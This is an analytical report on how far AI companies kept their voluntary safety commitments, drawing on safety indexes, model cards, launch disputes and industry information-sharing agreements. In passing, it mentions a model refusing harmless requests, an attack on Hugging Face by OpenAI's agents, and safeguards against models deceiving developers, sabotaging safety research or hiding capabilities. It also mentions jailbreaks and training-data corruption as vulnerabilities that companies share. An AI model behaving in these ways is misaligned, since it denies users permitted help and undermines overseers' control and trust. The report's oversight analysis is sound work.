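**Palantir** wrote that it does not focus on building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most of the commitments were designed for, and that it had "limited exposure" on the security of unreleased weights. This supports the assumption behind the security points that Wang and colleagues awarded it automatically. On red-teaming, Palantir attached a sensible guide to testing software that uses language models, but the guide is not a record of red-teaming.

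In the published emails, companies also tended to choose their own standard for what counted as progress:

- Google listed its signature on the Seoul commitments as progress on sharing information. It was using a new promise as evidence that it had kept an old one.
- OpenAI's list for the same commitment included panel discussions and receptions during the United Nations General Assembly. It also included early access for the US and UK safety institutes to a version of its o1 model, which is much closer to what the White House text asked for.
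- Under the promise to help citizens understand AI, OpenAI cited stories about its customers, including Moderna and the job site Indeed.
- Inflection named no project at all under the promise to help with society's greatest challenges. It described how it would evaluate one.

Most of the items in the companies' progress reports are probably true, and some are substantial, such as OpenAI's use of more than 70 outside experts to assess GPT-4o. But a company that writes its own progress report will put its best work first and fill the rest with whatever is available. A reader who has not checked the report against the wording of each commitment could easily assume that a long list covers everything the company promised.

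### The Future of Life Institute's index

The largest recent exercise of this kind is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see where the experts disagreed.

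The survey had 34 questions. Sixteen were about whistleblowing policies, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before release, and three about how companies use their own models internally. These topics are sensible to ask about because a company can have, for example, a good whistleblowing policy that no outsider has seen.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that replied ranked highest, averaging 1.83 on a scale where a C is 2.0, while the other four averaged 0.58.

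This gap has at least three explanations, all probably partly true. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Companies that reply can give the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company raises its score slightly just by taking part, which could decide close cases such as Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, 0.88 to 0.87.

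The index also has an entry on how far each signatory has carried out the Seoul commitments. The table shows those entries next to the reviewers' grades for safety frameworks. It leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never made the commitments.

| Company | Entry on the Seoul commitments | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B- | C+ | Yes |
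| Meta | Substantially implemented | C- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | In progress | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | In progress | C | C | Yes |
| xAI | In progress | D | F | No |
| Z.ai | No framework published | D- | D- | Yes |
| Mistral | No framework published | F | F | No |

xAI and Mistral did not reply, so their entries use only public evidence. The entries for the other five companies could also use what those companies told the institute.

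Meta's entry is better than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the reviewers graded its framework lower than either of theirs. The two columns measure different things, since a company can include every promised element in its framework and do most of them badly. Still, it is hard to see what Meta had implemented that OpenAI had not. SaferAI's researchers also scored OpenAI's framework well above Meta's.

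"Substantially implemented" also looks generous for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and it advises Anthropic to reverse its February 2026 retreat. Giving proper weight to paragraph IV's promise to stop would mean rating Anthropic lower, however good the rest of its policy is.

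xAI is described as "in progress", though it was sixteen months past the deadline. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's latest framework took effect after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so the entry does not reflect it. On the evidence the institute had, "nominal compliance" would be a better description.

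The index is more useful where the Future of Life Institute could compare a company's policies with its behaviour. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a conflict that a questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

### Is the index fair?

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Mistral publishes its model weights, so businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. It also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

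This objection has some merit, since a developer that releases its weights cannot monitor every use of them, and an index designed around companies that run their own models may undervalue the scrutiny that open release allows. But it doesn't excuse Mistral from the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for open models. Meta published a framework and also released the weights of its Llama models. Mistral could have used its own framework to explain why it considers open release safer.

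The institute's politics are a more general concern. It has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its worries, as Axios pointed out. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a comment for the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, which mostly allow release when competitors already pose a similar risk.

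Views like these probably affect the grades for strategy on existential risk, where no company got more than a D+, and may lower the overall grades. They matter much less for plain facts, such as whether Mistral or Z.ai has published a framework, which anyone who distrusts the institute can check.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the rising number of replies "shows that they care". Companies may also have learned that they score lower if they don't reply.

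### Sending in a reviewer

Questionnaires cannot establish whether a company's answers are true. That requires inspecting the company itself. In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer compares a company's promises with its internal records and reports the differences. The reviewer could count how many people can access Inflection's model weights, or read test results that a company considers too dangerous to publish, without making the details public. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

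It matters a lot who pays the reviewer. For future election accords, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund, with a board of academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors. That would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor or drop a critical one. Reviewers would still need access to secrets that companies want to protect, and some companies dislike outside review when it is legally required. IBM told FedScoop that mandatory third-party audits would be burdensome.

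Anthropic has made the strongest written commitment to independent review, promising in 2025 a roughly annual outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with commitments to third-party audits and advises Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own. But no company appears to have published an independent review of its compliance with either the White House or the Seoul commitments. Outside testers' reports on a model's abilities don't establish whether the company kept its promises.

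The White House accord of September 2026 has made outside audits more likely. It was a change of direction for the Trump administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the reasoning for outside audits is familiar from banking and other regulated industries, where managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work.

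According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027. Each company will hire its own auditor, without the common fund the Brennan Center wanted. The reviews will cover the 2026 accord, which leaves out most of what the companies promised in 2023 and 2024.

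## Testing and reporting when models were launched

Unlike a questionnaire, a model launch gives outsiders a date they can check a company's promises against. Since 2025, critics have used launch dates and system cards to accuse Google, OpenAI and xAI of breaking their commitments.

The table sets out four disputed launches, with dates from the companies' own documents and from press reports, chiefly in Fortune and TIME.

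| Model | Released | Safety report | Complaint | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card dated 16 April, results on dangerous abilities on 28 April | Report late and thin, no word on government testing | The release was "experimental", and Google is keeping its commitments |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | No report | GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model" |
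| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025, according to TIME | No report | None quoted by TIME |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | System card at launch | OpenAI left out safeguards that its own framework required | The critics misread the framework |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from launch to open letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card on 25 March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google's announcement did not mention safety, as Transformer noted at the time. Within days, Google made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

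On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, then told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was "experimental". She said Google gives such models a limited release, collects feedback, and publishes a card at the production launch. A week after the spokesperson's statement there was still no card, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted the omission with Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul.

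Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It has eight pages, including the cover, mostly about the model's design and benchmark scores. The safety results fill one small table of five automated tests, each scored relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text, the new model broke Google's content policies 3.6 percentage points less often. Google said the table left out human red-teaming. It also said it had run tests under its safety framework, but it gave no results and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card mentions no testers from outside the company.

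Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that had the missing results. It updated the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports tests in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and deception of developers. The March model solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges in one set, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks a model could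 pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had set off an early warning for hacking, which Google places well below the critical level.

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the activist group PauseAI published an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. According to TIME, they asked Google for a fixed timeline for safety reports on future models and a common-sense definition of deployment. Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul.

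### What "publicly report" requires

In the Seoul text's list of best practices, companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This commitment does not mention safety tests and has no deadline. The duty to be open about risk assessments is in paragraph VII, which also has no deadline.

The April card meets the first of these promises fairly well. It describes capabilities at length and intended uses briefly, and it mentions limitations such as invented facts and a tendency to refuse harmless requests in a "preachy" tone. It doesn't list inappropriate uses, though the May edition comes closer by listing six kinds of harmful content that Google tries to stop its models from producing. The April card does badly on paragraph VII, because it reports that Google ran tests under its safety framework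 but not how the model performed on them.

The parliamentarians relied on the Seoul commitments in their letter, but the White House text is a better standard for judging the content of a report, because commitment 6 lists what one should include. Google can't easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was out of scope, because it had advertised the model as ahead of its rivals, which puts it within even the narrowest reading of "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The April card complied only nominally, since it has no section on bias and no red-teaming results, both of which are on the list. The later editions filled the largest gap, on dangerous capabilities, but their table of routine safety tests still excludes human red-teaming.

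### Whether an experimental release counts

Neither text defines "deploy" or "release". Google's position is somewhat reasonable, because giving a new model to a limited group and learning from their experience is a cautious way to launch. A company that had to produce a full report at every stage might launch to everyone at once instead.

The release was not limited in any useful sense once every free user had the model. The White House promise also applies to "public releases", a plainer term than deployment, and it is hard to see how a product open to everyone could fall outside it. Google's own documents also weaken its case. In the April card, Google wrote that an internal council had reviewed the test data and "made release decisions". It ran the card's benchmarks on the 25 March model, and in May it clarified this by changing the name in the card from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)".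 Google was therefore not waiting for a finished version to describe, since the model it documented in April was the one people had been using for three weeks.

If labeling a model "experimental" were enough to exempt it from reporting, a company could also keep the label and avoid reporting permanently. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its published cards, the company released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "as an experimental model only".

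### Whether a late report breaks the promise

Under the literal wording of both promises, publishing a model report late, even by 34 days, doesn't break either one. The Seoul drafters could have set a deadline for these reports, as they did for safety frameworks, but they didn't.

However, the purpose of the promise counts against Google. The White House text introduces commitment 6 by acknowledging that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use". Google's users had no model card for three weeks and no results on dangerous abilities for nearly five. A promise without a date usually means within a reasonable time, which is short when a company has already run the tests, as Google told Fortune it had.

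The delay seems to have weakened the promise rather than breached a specific term. OpenAI also reported late. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same gap as before Google's first model card. Google also said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after general release. It did publish one, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Bankston worried that under such a policy Google might not report separately on versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

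### Who tested Gemini from outside

In a background note to the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argued more specifically that Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I by publishing late and not mentioning external tests, and had "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII.

PauseAI's version of the argument about paragraph I is weak, because that paragraph is about assessing risks before deployment, not publishing the assessment. Under it, companies "should" consider results from outside evaluators, but only "as appropriate".

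Google's record is weaker on paragraph VIII, which covers explaining how outsiders take part. When Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, the company's statement did not address the question. The 28 April card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. According to PauseAI, none of the technical reports that followed named the testers or stated whether a government was involved.

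Google answered only in August, when TIME asked. It said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME did not report how long any of the testers had, or whether the other three began before the launch.

From April to August, Google complied with paragraph VIII only nominally for this model, disclosing that outsiders were involved and little else. Google could fairly argue that the paragraph asks for a general description of a company's process, which need not be repeated for every model. But it also declined to tell a reporter whether governments test its models, so it was not explaining how governments are involved. The answer in August mostly fixed this, though it came five months after the launch and was given only to a journalist.

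Google's admission raises the question of whether outside experts began testing before the release on 25 March, which is more serious than the missing names. Under White House commitment 1, companies promised red-teaming that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases". Testing that starts after the release can still find problems, but it can't inform the decision to release. Google kept this promise if Apollo Research or any of the other outside testers started before 25 March, and broke it if none did. The verdict is undetermined, but Google could settle it by publishing the four start dates.

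### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on Monday 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first card. OpenAI published no system card for the model and did not plan to. "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," a spokesperson explained in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them that Wednesday.

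The benchmark table in Google's May card, which uses the scores rival developers reported for their own models, supports OpenAI's claim. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, compared with 84.0% for the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a test of fixing real software faults, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, Gemini 63.8% and Claude 70.3%. Both rivals were already available when GPT-4.1 came out, so it trailed the best models even before OpenAI's release two days later.

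That is enough for the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Under the White House text, the answer depends on what "current" means in the scope clause. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, OpenAI owed a report that it refused to write. But the promise has no end date, so "current" seems more naturally to mean the frontier on the day of release, and OpenAI probably did not breach the commitment.

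The launch of GPT-4.1 shows that the promises use the wrong test, because whether a rival can do more has no bearing on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, GPT-4o, to be below its danger thresholds, but it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds. The report on the stronger o3 offers some reassurance, but o3 is a different model with its own safety training.

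### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 29 August, TIME reported that the company had yet to publish any safety report on it. By then the model had been out for at least four weeks, longer than Google took to produce its first card. xAI never made the White House commitments, so it owed only the thinner report that the Seoul text asks for.

xAI has less of an excuse than either Google or OpenAI. Grok 4 was a full product launch, and the company would have to argue that its own flagship was not frontier AI. It also had no finished safety framework until 20 August. People who used Grok 4 in its first weeks therefore had neither a report on the model nor a policy that covered it. On TIME's evidence this was non-compliance at the end of August 2025, and a card that appeared afterwards would turn a missing report into a late one.

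Meta published its model card for Llama 4 on time, in April 2025, but the card contained little information. Kahn and Nolan found it about as short as Google's first card for Gemini, and safety experts criticised both cards in similar terms.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a rule its author called ambiguous

The 2026 complaint against OpenAI differs from earlier ones in that the company published its system card on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been less careful, posting that the model "hits" high. OpenAI announced safety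 training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement against misuse.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, objected within days. When a model's hacking ability is high, OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the launch, and alleged that the company had violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

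OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the rule, and that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), and said it had clarified the intent in the system card.

OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along, since a rule about models that go rogue makes more sense for models that can act alone for days. But it published the clarification together with the first model to trigger the rule, too late for outsiders to object before the launch, and it chose the reading that let the launch go ahead. The Seoul text permits companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and a paragraph in a system card narrowly meets that condition. OpenAI complied in substance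 with its commitment to report publicly. Whether it followed its own framework depends on a sentence that it admits is unclear, so "broken" would be too strong a verdict.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a safety framework and a system card. Nobody could have made the same complaint about Grok 4 in July 2025, because xAI had not published a finished version of either document. Counting public accusations would therefore make the more open companies look worse than they are.

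### Government testing before release

Governments wanted access to new models from the start, but companies were slow to give it. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not let the UK institute test their models before release. A month later, a spokesperson for the British science department said the agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly raised pre-deployment access at the Seoul summit.

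The Seoul commitments do not require a company to give any government a model before launch. The only government that Paragraph I names as a possible evaluator is a company's "home government", which AGORA's copy of the text defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though DeepMind is in London. Google therefore broke no clear term by sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro late with the British institute, even if the delay frustrated the institute's purpose. In April, Google did not answer the question of whether the American institute had received the model at all, and its answer in August, as TIME reported it, covered only the British institute.

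Access has depended on the company and the model. Google had given the UK institute access to earlier generations of Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the American institute in 2024. Most of these steps go beyond what the companies had promised.

By 2026 the US government was regularly reviewing new models with the major developers, but the public could see less of how the reviews worked. In August the White House discussed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. The executive order behind the framework rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be good security reasons for withholding some of the tests, but outsiders can learn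 very little from a company's statement that its model was reviewed if they don't know what the review involved.

Many signatories have no outside testing on record. When Wang and colleagues audited the White House signatories at the end of 2024, they gave half of them no credit for outside testing, although at least one of those companies, IBM, had hired outside testers. The audit did not cover the ten companies that agreed only to the Seoul commitments.

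### What a system card can prove

A system card is good evidence that a company reported certain tests and results, but much weaker evidence that the tests were adequate. A company that invented tests or results would be taking a large risk, since outside researchers can rerun many of the tests once the model is public.

Google's two model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro give different scores for the same model. In April, Google reported that the March version scored 12.6 percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on following instructions. In May, it put the gain at 4.3 points. The reported improvement in safety fell from 4.2 points to 0.8 for images and rose from 3.6 to 7.0 for text. Google explained that it had improved its evaluations in the meantime and that readers should not compare the figures directly. That is a reasonable explanation, and Google deserves credit for giving it, but a reader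 in April could not have known how much the numbers depended on the test.

Google's May card also omits some test results. In the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google reports "solely on internal evaluations". It adds that it does not run open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks itself, but that its external testers do cover chemistry. The card therefore leaves out the results of work on chemical risks that only the external testers did.

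A card also can't establish that the tests influenced the release. Google gives no date for the hacking tests that set off its early warning. If it ran them before 25 March, it released the model knowing about the warning and didn't tell the public for a month; if it ran them afterwards, it released the model without knowing. Google might reply that this doesn't matter, because tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had already given it "confidence" that the new model would stay below the critical levels. It designs its early warnings so that, if a model doesn't trigger one, it can safely assume that models built before the next round of tests will also stay below those levels. Bankston had suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests or was holding back the results. The card leaves open a third possibility, that Google relied partly on results from an older model when it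 decided to launch.

Inferring a model's risks from tests of its predecessor is defensible only if capabilities grow smoothly. Paragraph I asks companies to assess "that model or system" before deploying it, and such an inference is at best a limited form of assessment. Google responded to the warning by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It also reran some of the hacking tests on the May version, which solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version. For the other three areas, it relied on the March results.

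To show that testing affected a launch decision, a company would have to publish the date of each test, the result that would have delayed the launch, and any changes it made because of the testers' findings. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text asks for the test dates or the changes. The Seoul text does ask for thresholds, which should show what result would delay a launch, but a company and its critics can still disagree about what it has to do once a model crosses one, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

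## Information sharing between companies and with governments

In both sets of commitments, the companies promised to "work toward" information sharing, most of which would happen in private. Joining a forum, signing an agreement to share, and sharing something are separate steps. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had all joined by the end of 2024 and signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information, but it did not name any company that had done so. The White House text firmly requires only joining a forum, and the Seoul text requires none of the three steps.

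### How little the texts require

The companies' July 2023 promise to share information was weaker than the announcement suggested. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a same-day summary by an American standards body, says the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". In the full White House text, they promise only to work toward sharing information about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

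The Seoul text is even less specific on this point. AGORA's copy has the same "work toward" wording and doesn't specify who should share what with whom. Paragraph VII covers giving governments the details that a company can't publish, but it applies only "as appropriate" and doesn't mention accidents or attacks.

It is therefore hard to break these promises except by doing nothing at all.

### The Forum's agreement

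In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others. On 28 March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues' audit credited all six companies with sharing information, though its cut-off was three months before the agreement. Members had shared a little information before the agreement, mostly things they were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

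The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share the likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

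The first and last of these match two of the White House subjects fairly well. The remaining White House subject, trust and safety risks, is much broader than anything in the agreement, which is meant for severe dangers to national security and public safety. For example, a company that found its chatbot was harming children would probably have to tell its competitors through another channel.

The Frontier Model Forum chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a short list of risks brings together the teams who work on them and spares everyone large amounts of material they can't use. The brief also lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all limited to safety and security. For example, a member can use another company's jailbreak to test its own models or to create training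 data that fixes a known safety gap. Without limits like these, a company would have good reason not to describe a new capability to its closest competitors.

Competition law may partly explain why this took twenty months. Rivals who exchange information about unreleased products risk an antitrust complaint, and the Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' lawyers. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that companies still needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share.

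Meserole added that guidance would be especially valuable on "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. This is a safety problem because it can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem because the copy competes with the original, so the members would have reason to share information about it even without their White House commitments.

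The agreement allows members to share information but doesn't require them to. Going by the Forum's description, a company could sign it, read what other members share and contribute nothing.

### Whether members have shared anything

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that member firms "have successfully shared the covered information". It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes.

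The update doesn't identify any company, case or date, or give the number of items shared. All six companies may have contributed in all three categories, or two may have exchanged jailbreaks while the others only received them. The Future of Life Institute similarly complained that the Frontier Model Forum had not explained which firms or what kinds of incidents were involved. In May the Forum went slightly further, writing that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

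Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing the number of items each company contributed in each category would not help them, and it would show whether any company was free-riding.

The Forum is an industry-supported body reporting on its own members, so its statement is about as reliable as a company's own account. The statement is probably true, because the six companies know whether they received anything, and inventing the exchange would be a foolish risk for little gain. Together with the signed agreement, it is enough to establish substantive compliance by all six with the promise to work toward sharing information with other companies. The available evidence does not show whether any particular member, such as Meta or Amazon, has ever shared anything.

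### The twenty companies outside the Forum

Twenty of the 26 companies that made either set of commitments don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the agreement has so far been closed to them. In February 2026, however, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

Ten of the twenty companies made the White House commitments: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They arguably meet the duty to join a forum through their membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, because that duty is mainly about shared standards. IBM and Salesforce also had the AI Alliance as a possible channel.

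The other ten companies agreed only to the Seoul commitments, so they never promised to join an information-sharing group. They are 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute looked for signs that xAI and Mistral had shared information with other companies and found none. The verdict for both is undetermined because a private exchange between companies would leave no public trace.

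Some of these companies do have to report to regulators. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice and xAI has signed the code's chapter on safety and security, which requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Chinese rules require Z.ai to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by its users. But a regulator isn't a substitute for a forum of companies, because it may not pass the information on to other companies.

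The gap matters most for xAI, whose models compete with those of the Forum's members. A method of bypassing one company's safeguards may well work on another's, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to warn xAI, or xAI to warn anyone else.

### Channels to governments

Governments are also outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, even though the Forum's founding mandate included them. In May 2026, almost three years after its founding, the Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Companies have therefore dealt with governments one at a time.

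In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, in 2024, to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) access to new models. By June 2026, according to Meserole, "many" frontier developers had voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI. He cited a Guardian report from the previous month about a deal between the government and technology firms to review models for national security before release. The deal apparently involved Google, Microsoft and xAI. If xAI is included, it has a channel to the government but not to its competitors.

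A company report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, evidently from OpenAI, mentions testing with the American and British institutes and with the private testers METR and Apollo. According to the report, the company includes their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Anthropic and Google have also filed reports under this G7 scheme, whose questions cover incident management among other topics. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not filed one by June 2026.

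Access to a model is valuable, but it doesn't replace information from the company. A government tester who has a few weeks with a finished model may miss something the company's staff noticed during training, and won't learn about a later attack on the company unless someone reports it.

Meserole's testimony contains some indirect evidence that information was not reaching the people who needed it. He argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone, yet policymakers' awareness of that trend had been "relatively low". By then, companies had been working toward sharing information with governments for almost three years. This is weak evidence against the companies, because the trend was visible in public results and policymakers may not have been paying attention. The specialists at CAISI may also have known about it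 all along.

### Policies on notifying the authorities

A written notification policy is firmer than a voluntary channel because it commits the company before there is bad news. The table draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute (2025), which described companies' policies in November 2025, and on the institute's later index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The 2025 entries for OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai come from their own answers to a survey, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025.

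| Company | Position in 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Procedure for reporting incidents by the legal deadlines |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims to share" information if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Same |
| Meta | None found | Summaries of risks from internal use of models, "as appropriate" |
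| Mistral | Not covered | None found |
| OpenAI | No written requirement | No written requirement |
| xAI | No written requirement | None found |
| Z.ai | Written policy to notify a regulator | Same |

Anthropic's 2025 promise was the clearest of these, since it had a defined trigger and used the word "will". Its 2026 entry describes a procedure the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, so it is weaker evidence of voluntary action. Google's wording lets the company decide whether the risk is material, whether its safeguards have dealt with it and whether telling a government would help.

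The entry for xAI is slightly unfair because it omits the "may notify" wording in the company's August 2025 framework, although that wording doesn't commit xAI to notifying anyone.

The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI under government notifications as having "no written requirement to notify any external body". This entry is based on a much narrower survey question. OpenAI was asked whether it has a formal written policy to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if the company won't release the model. It chose "No policy". Its answer doesn't cover cyberattacks, accidents or misuse by customers, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI never tells governments anything.

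OpenAI's answer seems reliable because the company gave the same one in the survey published in July 2025. The index prints a Google answer about Gemini in OpenAI's column on the same page, but a similar misprint is unlikely to explain the same answer appearing in both surveys. OpenAI issued a new framework in June 2026, after or around the time the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the company's policy may have changed.

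The lack of a policy doesn't break either set of commitments, because neither calls for one. But by OpenAI's own account, its written policies would not require it to tell anyone if its tests showed that an unreleased model had crossed its most dangerous threshold. The institute advises OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities in such cases.

Z.ai reported the strictest policy of the three companies in the July 2025 survey, along with a 24-hour line to government agencies. But its answers deserve less trust, because it also claimed in the survey to have published a safety framework. METR never found one, and a year later the company told the institute that it had not published one. Outsiders also can't tell much from a policy triggered by a threshold if they can't read what the threshold is.

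### Notice after an incident

Information sharing seems meant for incidents like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the voluntary commitments barely cover them.

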